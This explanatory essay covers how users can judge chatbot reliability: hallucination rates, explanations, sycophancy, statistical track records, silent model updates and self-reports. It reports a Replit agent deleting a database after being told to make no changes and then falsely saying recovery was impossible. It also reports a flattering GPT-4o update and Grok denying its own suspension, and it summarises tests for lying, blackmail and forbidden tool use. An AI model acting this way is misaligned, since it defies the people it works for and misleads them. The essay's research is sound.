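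These percentages cover only the questions that a model fails to get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. The best models get most of the test right. By the firm's other scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most knowledgeable model in the October ranking, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving aside partial answers, about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's, so a user could rely more on Carbon's answers even though Fable got more questions right.

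The wording of an answer does not reveal this difference. A model can state a guess as plainly as a fact, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary user also cannot estimate the rate, because that takes many questions with known answers. Past experience with a company's models is little help, because the rate can change sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on an earlier version of the test had dropped from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

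Users who want this information must therefore rely on the tester. A company could inflate its score on a public test by training its model on the questions, but Artificial Analysis keeps some of them private. In October 2026, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so there was little sign of this.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

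Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and these may help a user judge an answer or merely make it more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

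Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five versions. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the long working text it produces before answering) or a summary of it, similar to what leading chatbots display. The rest saw arguments another model wrote afterwards, either only for the answer or both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
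|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference, but their figures do not support this. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer. Traces mainly led people to accept more of the right answers. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference could easily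 be chance, as could the 7-point benefit of the two-sided argument.

The participants' own ratings are better evidence of a problem, because feeling that they understood how the AI had reached its answer was no sign that the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful for understanding this, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. They called the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it after the answer already existed.

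The best kind of explanation also depends on how accurate the system is. In this study, it was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those who saw a one-sided argument would have judged about 71% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who saw both sides. Two-sided arguments also make people doubt some right answers, which lowers their accuracy more when most answers are right. But they help people reject wrong answers, which matters most when accepting one would have serious consequences.

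Larger experiments give firmer evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the system's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed more with the wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

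In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Each participant saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the predictions more often but did not make their own predictions more accurate, apparently because they also followed more of GPT-4o's wrong predictions. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to make some explanations extremely persuasive, and these used exaggerated and manipulative language. People followed the predictions less often with these explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because obvious attempts to persuade make people more wary than a reasonable tone does.

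Asking another AI system to judge an explanation may not help. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had two language models assess forecasts of a household's energy use. Explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but raised the confidence they reported. Placebo text raised it too, so the increase came from the presence of extra text rather than its content. This is weak evidence about human readers, but it is a reason not to treat a second chatbot as a neutral judge of the first one's arguments.

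### Agreeable and human-like answers

A chatbot can also win trust by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Palod and colleagues suggest that training contributes to it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate pleasing answers highly. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm and satisfying made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

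Agreement from a chatbot that would agree whatever the user thought provides no evidence, according to Goldman's formula for a second expert. A single friendly reply does not show whether the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite view. The user can learn more by asking again in a new conversation without giving an opinion, or by claiming to believe the opposite. If the answer follows the user's opinion each time, it is not evidence about the question. If it stays the same, it isn't flattery, though it may still be wrong.

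Agreement can mislead people even when nobody is flattering them. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, when a team began with a wrong answer that one of its AI systems happened to share, the team failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this mistake, which Gor and colleagues attribute to the teams' overconfidence in their first judgments. A sycophantic chatbot would produce this false confirmation far more often than an independent one.

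Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American users of Reddit, a discussion site, a page with a built-in AI assistant. One version of the assistant only summarised the post, while another also labelled its topic and checked its facts. Each version appeared with or without a short panel explaining its analysis. People noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the panel reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent. This result does not contradict the experiments in which explanations increased agreement, because people in this study had no answer to accept or reject.

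People who saw the assistant as more human-like were more likely to think that it cared about their interests. They were not reliably more likely to think it competent or principled once Mao and colleagues controlled for how intelligent it seemed. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how human-like the assistant was. If a human-like manner does cause people to assume good intentions, it is poor evidence of those intentions, since any company can make its product sound warm.

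Mao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a human-like design may keep trust high when a system becomes less reliable. Trust would then have poor resolution, because it would not fall with the system's reliability.

### Explanations that a user can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which is why explanations sometimes help but often do not. In this account, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

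Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a user must trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can check in seconds whether it runs through a wall, which is much easier than finding a path. The user can then accept the good paths and spend time only on the mazes where the system went wrong, so the two together can outperform either alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than the user. A drawn path can confirm that the maze has a solution, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is none, and a system that says "no path exists" has nothing comparable to draw.

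Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people verify the answer as the drawn path does. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that most influenced its prediction, such as age and previous arrests, but a judge can't tell from the list whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known, so the match between verifiability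 and better performance is weaker support for their account than a successful prediction would be.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when a fictional system gave links to real, relevant pages and no explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Unlike the broken and irrelevant links that Li and Aral planted, these could help people find the right answer. Participants who opened a link beside a wrong answer ended up with the right one 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though participants chose whether to click. When the system gave an explanation along with the links, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, close to the level with neither.

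Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. One such answer from the system stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which works out to about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. A reader can look for contradictions without outside help, but finding none proves little, because a consistent explanation can still rest on a false figure.

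In the quiz tournament, players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an AI system's explanation cited specific clues from the question. A player can check whether a cited clue fits the proposed answer. But Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted explanations because they contained quotations, which were not among the features that predicted a correct answer. Any model can quote, so a quotation helps only users who check that it supports the conclusion.

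Sometimes a user can't check anything in an answer, and the most useful thing a chatbot can add is a warning that it may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers least when they began "I am not sure" and most when they began "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching this wording to a model's internal confidence, the researchers went back to the ratings they had collected and kept only those where the two already matched, such as an unsure opening on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though still not as good as the models' internal confidence. The researchers did not test the matched wording on new people.

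To help its users, a company could make its chatbot's wording match the model's confidence. It could also make the chatbot sound sure of everything, or add the same cautious phrase to every reply to protect itself from complaints. A user reading one answer cannot tell which policy the company chose. To learn whether "I am not sure" means anything in a particular product, the user would have to track how often answers with and without that phrase turned out to be right.

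## A user's own run of good answers

Few people count how often a chatbot is right. They remember that it fixed a spreadsheet and planned a good holiday, so they trust its next answer. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence about an expert, and a user's own experience is a track record that no company compiled. But that record is a good guide only if the user noticed the chatbot's mistakes and the next question resembles the earlier ones.

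### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to others. They call the pattern the "human generalization function" and write it as b(x | x′, f). Here f is a language model, x′ is a question that a person has seen it answer, and x is a different question. The function gives the probability, in that person's opinion, that the model will answer x correctly. Suppose someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism, then sees it fail a chemistry question and lowers the estimate to 45%. The change in belief is

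b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f) = 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15

Vafa and colleagues' online survey followed the same steps. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected for the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. Its predictions were fairly accurate, so people generalise in a predictable way. It predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

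A correct answer from an AI system can mislead users about whether it will solve a similar problem. People who saw the model Llama 2 work out which position a football player held after a series of swaps became more confident that it could solve another puzzle of the same kind. It failed the second puzzle, which differed from the first in little more than the players' starting positions.

### How a better model can do worse

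Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying A, the user sees that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. After trying B, the user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. In the researchers' notation,

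performance in use = sum over questions of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h is the share of the user's requests that consist of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The result is 1 for A and 0.67 for B. A better model has more right answers, but these can also tempt people to use it for the wrong questions.

B also gave the user 100 more right answers than A, so B is worse only if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, as it would with drug doses but perhaps not with ideas for dinner. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100c, so B is worse when c is greater than 1.

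Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by estimating how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models, all now old. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but lowest for users who would need to be 99% sure. The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, but their results are weak evidence for this. The eight scores at the 99% threshold ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, and with 500 sampled pairs of questions, the differences may be chance. The score at that threshold also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, so getting fewer questions wrong doesn't raise GPT-4's score.

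### Judging an AI system like a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for these mistakes. People assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, which the paper calls human projection. The assumption works for humans, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. But when Dreyfuss and Raux tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 school mathematics problems, it was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one. It got 82% right overall, compared with 67% for adults. Participants still expected it to do worse on hard problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

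Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between a human and an AI system, and told them after each whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Giving humans the easy problems and the AI system the hard ones was the best policy, and would have solved 72% on average. When the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When it was presented as a "black box", only 15% did. Few chatbot users ever get accurate feedback on 60 answers in a row, and these participants often drew the wrong conclusion even with it.

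People can also abandon a good system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents failed answers from Dewey, a usually helpful parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install it nor advice on baby food helps, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable ones.

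In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed little between people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and those who saw it fail on complicated ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if they can see it clearly, as they could in this experiment.

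Trust therefore changed in the right direction, but not by much. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate should have bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten attempts and up to 25 cents after five. Participants had reason to be more cautious, because ten attempts are few and success also depended on how well they wrote their instructions.

### What sixty good answers prove

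Suppose a user has checked 60 answers and found no mistakes. If the chatbot's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the probability of a clean run of n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 60 answers with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/60, or 5%. The user can reasonably rule out an error rate of one in ten, but not one in thirty.

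A friend's run of correct answers is weaker evidence than the user's own, because people with good experiences are more likely to recommend a product. If a million people each checked 60 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, about 1,800 of them, or one in 550, would find no errors.

The rule also assumes the user notices every error. If the user notices only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). A user who notices a quarter of errors and finds none in 60 answers can conclude only that the error rate is below about 20%.

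A quarter may even be generous. For Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, 21 people in a pilot study judged an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Six of them noticed when the advice broke a requirement in their instructions, and only one noticed when it contradicted its own source. That is a tiny sample, but it shows how much the bound depends on the kind of error:

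| Answers with no error noticed | User notices every error | User notices 1 in 4 | User notices 1 in 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 40% | no limit |
| 60 | 5% | 20% | no limit |
| 300 | 1% | 4% | 21% |

"No limit" means that the run doesn't rule out any error rate. Even if all 60 answers contained an error, a user who notices one error in 21 would have about a 5% chance of noticing none.

A chatbot's design can lower the share of its errors that people notice. Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiment with 180 people. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before giving advice. Those participants felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the advice and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged. Most of the 180 had said they always or often check details themselves when working with AI.

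Comparing two chatbots takes far more answers than testing one. The usual formula for the number of checked answers needed from each is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives roughly 1,100 answers from each chatbot. A user who checked five a day from each would need more than seven months. Yet the second chatbot makes twice as many mistakes, which matters to anyone who uses it for years. Large differences require far fewer answers, about 32 from each chatbot for error rates of 5% and 30%.

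### Which answers people check

These calculations treat the checked answers as a random sample of all the answers the user will rely on. They rarely are, because people can check an answer only if they know the subject or can look it up. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One participant looked for a "weird way to say it", which would not catch a fluent mistake. Someone who knows a lot about cooking and little about tax law may see many correct answers about recipes, then trust the system with a tax return because of them.

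People who lack the knowledge to check an answer may also mark a right answer as wrong. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), working on a machine-learning exercise, mistakenly believed that the model in it was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones). The participant rated the chatbot as unreliable because it correctly disagreed, so a more flattering chatbot would have had a better record with this user.

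*The Decision to Verify* found that people who understood chatbots better were no more likely to check an answer, but did better when the chatbot was wrong. Their knowledge seems to have helped them judge what they found. Whether people checked depended mainly on their own habits, whatever the question. A user who seldom checks will therefore have a short record of checked answers, even after years of daily use.

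Easy questions also make up most of a user's record, because people ask more of them and can check them quickly. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 20% of hard ones, and a user checks 57 easy answers and three hard ones. The user has about a 29% chance of finding no errors. Those 60 good answers would be weak evidence about hard questions, because only three of them concern hard questions, and three good answers cannot rule out an error rate as high as 63%.

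Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an imaginary bridge to show why an average can mislead users about an AI system with uneven abilities. The bridge has pylons where the system has reliable knowledge. Half the spans between them are two metres long and safe, and half are eight metres long and unsafe, so the average span is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If a user's questions fall evenly along the bridge, most of them land on the long spans. A user who could see the pylons would use the system only on the short spans, but Gans shows that learning their positions from experience is slow when there are many kinds of task. People's assumptions add to the difficulty. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's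 different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### When the model changes

A run of good answers is evidence about the model that gave them, and the company can replace that model without changing the name on the screen. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail.

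Good impressions from users were part of the problem. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. In a trial before release, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later said that was the wrong decision.

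Users did complain about the tone, and a change that large is easy to notice, but a smaller one may not be. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* used two chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users, and most didn't notice the difference. Those who did tended to attribute it to the task or to how they had worded their questions. A user whose chatbot gets worse at dates or dosages has even fewer signs of the change.

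OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a user who wanted to tell a chatbot with a 2% error rate from one with a 4% rate before the next update would have to check about 16 answers a day from each. The company promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, along with their known limitations. If it keeps that promise, which users cannot check, they will know when their record of past answers may no longer apply. Developers who connect to the models directly have had more choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that they could use an option that always led to the newest ChatGPT model, or GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered as a steadier alternative.

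### Accuracy figures and warnings

A developer has tested its system on far more cases than any user will check, and could publish the result. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested what people do when such a figure differs from their own experience. The 1,994 participants in the first experiment predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each time, they saw a computer model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and others read no figure. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone learned that the model had got about 80% of the first 20 right.

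Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%, although the predictions on their screens were identical. Afterwards the stated accuracy still mattered, but much less. In two further experiments, the researchers varied the model's actual accuracy in the first half. People followed the model more when it had done better, whatever stated accuracy they had read. When it had been right only 55% of the time, a stated accuracy of 90% no longer had a clearly different effect from one of 60%.

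That was a reasonable reaction to a poor run, since a model that is right 90% of the time would almost never get only 11 of 20 predictions right. A score of 16 out of 20 is much less informative, because it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. People who had read that the model was right 90% of the time in a large test had little reason to change their minds after that score, unless they thought the test cases were unlike their own. The participants were also better informed than most users, because the researchers counted the right answers for them.

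Telling people about a system's weaknesses seems to have only a small effect on how they judge it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults an AI system that assesses photographs of moles for skin cancer. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Compared with people who had seen no examples, this group rated individual predictions somewhat differently, and on some measures their ratings were closer to the system's real accuracy. The warning had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole once Ventura and colleagues allowed for differences between participants.

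People's ratings also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases each person judged. Nobody told them which predictions were right, so this is weak evidence about whether people learn from experience. Using a system repeatedly without checking its answers does not give a user a track record to judge it by, even if the system begins to feel familiar.

The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than what they read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the system's accuracy, while what they read explained about 3%. But the system was right more often in some sets than in others, so this gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same trust ratings. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, about as much as what people read did.

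### A sensible private test

An ordinary user can still run a useful test if it is narrow. The treasurer of a sports club, for example, might want a chatbot to read photographs of receipts and list the date, shop and total. The club's accounts already contain the right answers for old receipts, so the treasurer could test the chatbot on 30 old receipts, including plenty of crumpled, handwritten and foreign ones, and check every result against the accounts, even if it looks right. Each receipt should go into a new conversation, without a hint about the total. It also helps to decide beforehand how many errors would be too many, and to note the date and the model's name.

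If the chatbot misreads six of the 30 receipts, the treasurer has learned in an evening that it is not good enough. If it reads all 30 correctly, its error rate on similar receipts is probably below 10%. A chatbot that misreads 2% of receipts would pass this test more than half the time. The result applies only to receipts, so it is no reason to trust the chatbot's advice on the club's insurance. After an update, the treasurer can test it on the same 30 receipts again, which would reveal a serious decline but not a slight one.

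No private test of this size can rule out rare but serious errors, such as a chatbot overlooking a dangerous drug interaction once in 1,000 answers. By the 3/n rule, ruling out an error rate that high would take about 3,000 checked answers without a mistake, so the user needs a larger record from someone else, such as a regulator. If the treasurer's club has 400 receipts a year, an error rate just under 10% could still mean nearly 40 wrong entries, but the treasurer could catch most of them just by comparing each total with the bank statement.

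## Asking a chatbot about itself

It takes seconds to ask a chatbot what it can do, why it gave an answer or what went wrong, while a careful test takes an evening. The chatbot's replies are self-reports, meaning an AI system's statements about its own identity, abilities, reasons or behaviour. Two incidents from the summer of 2025 show how misleading self-reports can be.

### A suspended account and a deleted database

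In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users asked Grok why. According to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), some answers gave as the reason its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, while others cited technical bugs or X's policy on hateful conduct. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, quotes an answer in French that cited statistics on homicide rates by race. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes an answer in which Grok denied that it had been suspended and called the screenshot of the suspension a fake.

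The denial was false, but the reason for the suspension is uncertain. X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it. Musk owns both X and xAI and had an interest in playing down talk of censorship, so the answer about Gaza may have been correct. But a user who asked once got one plausible answer and no sign that other users were getting different ones.

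A month earlier, xAI had investigated why Grok was posting offensive comments. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes experiments on Grok's instructions, including removing parts to see what changed (ablation). The company traced the behaviour to particular lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Users have to take xAI's word for the result, but such experiments can find a cause, whereas asking Grok only produces another answer to check.

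The other incident involved a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on request. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the company Replit's agent. The agent deleted the app's database after Lemkin told it to make no more changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent also said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked.

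The agent's account therefore mixed true, false and unverifiable statements. It admitted the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed. Its claim that the data were beyond recovery was false. Nobody can confirm that it panicked, which may just be a phrase that people use when they apologise. Outsiders can't reconstruct the whole exchange because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish all his prompts. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

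The false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on data that Replit still had. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide as stating that a rollback reverses "any database changes", which could have raised doubts about the claim. The guide also described rollback as a feature of the development environment, which left some doubt about whether it covered a live database until the user tried it.

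### What a model has to go on

A language model can draw on its training, on the instructions its company adds, and on the conversation so far. Most of the training text is older than the model, so it contains much about earlier chatbots and little about the new one. Developers can partly fill this gap by training the model to state its name and maker. A model may also correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that it may do so only because its training included that description, without examining its own internals.

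The company's instructions may include the product's name, the date and a list of features. An agent's conversation also contains the commands it has run and their results. Replit's agent had good grounds for admitting that it had deleted the database, since the command was probably still in the conversation. It would have had to check Replit's servers to find out whether a usable copy existed.

Models have no direct access to their company's decisions, its moderation records or conversations with other users. When people asked Grok about the suspension, it could draw on public posts and the usual reasons for suspensions, and most of its answers resemble a list of those reasons. Lying would require the agent to know that the rollback worked, and there is no evidence that it knew this, although Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie".

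A model can get its own name wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) sorts such mistakes into types: a model may claim to be a competitor's model, direct users to another product's documentation, or claim abilities that only another model has. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training text contained many of ChatGPT's answers. Giving the expected name isn't strong evidence of a model's identity either, because a company can write any name into the model's instructions. Identifying a model reliably requires external tests.

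A chatbot may also apologise for something it didn't do. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation that began with a complaint about advice on hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT apologised, though it had never given that advice. If a chatbot apologises whether or not it made a mistake, its apology isn't evidence of one. In Lemkin's case, Masad's public confirmation was much better evidence of the deletion than the agent's expressed remorse.

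### Asking a model how it would behave

A model that has no access to its company's records might still be able to describe its own habits accurately. A user could ask whether it would abandon a right answer if someone objected, and use the reply to decide how far to trust it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such replies are accurate.

They used nine evaluations of AI behaviour:

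- bias by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on factual questions
- giving up correct answers when a user objects
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules at a customer's insistence
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and other serious harm when an agent's goals are under threat

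Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, six of them small or medium-sized. They ran the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without a reasoning stage and counted each setting separately, which makes twelve entries.

One experiment, for example, measured how easily a model gives way to a user who disagrees. The model answered 20 questions in each of many academic subjects, and whenever it was correct, a simulated user insisted on another option. The model's rate for each subject was the share of correct answers it then dropped. In separate conversations, the model was given a description of the situation and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would give way. The score for its predictions was their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

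| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown its own past results | +0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same past results | +0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
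| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

When the models were given only a description, their answers about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Showing them the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was +0.28. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the models' answers about themselves need not reflect self-knowledge.

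This generic question is the most important control in the study. If every chatbot gives way more often on law than on mathematics, a model that predicts this about itself will score well, but the same prediction would be just as accurate for any other chatbot. Researchers therefore have to keep the information the same and change only the subject of the question to find out whether an answer reflects the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. A user who wants to know which of two chatbots is more likely to give way would therefore learn almost nothing by asking them.

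A test can't detect self-knowledge where all models behave alike. On factual questions, the models shared nearly all the reliable variation because they found the same subjects hard. They differed most on the two airline tests. When the models could see the items in those tests, the question about the model itself predicted behaviour better than the generic one, by 0.20 on each test. That could be a trace of self-knowledge, but each model had only seven situations to predict in those tests, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour about as well as its own did.

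The +0.04 correlation also reflects how the models answered. Many predicted 0% for every situation, and Blandfort and Pawar scored any constant prediction as zero. When they had the models choose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour, the correlation rose to +0.22. Asking a chatbot which of two tasks it would handle worse may therefore tell a user more than asking whether it ever makes mistakes, though the answer may still describe chatbots in general rather than that one.

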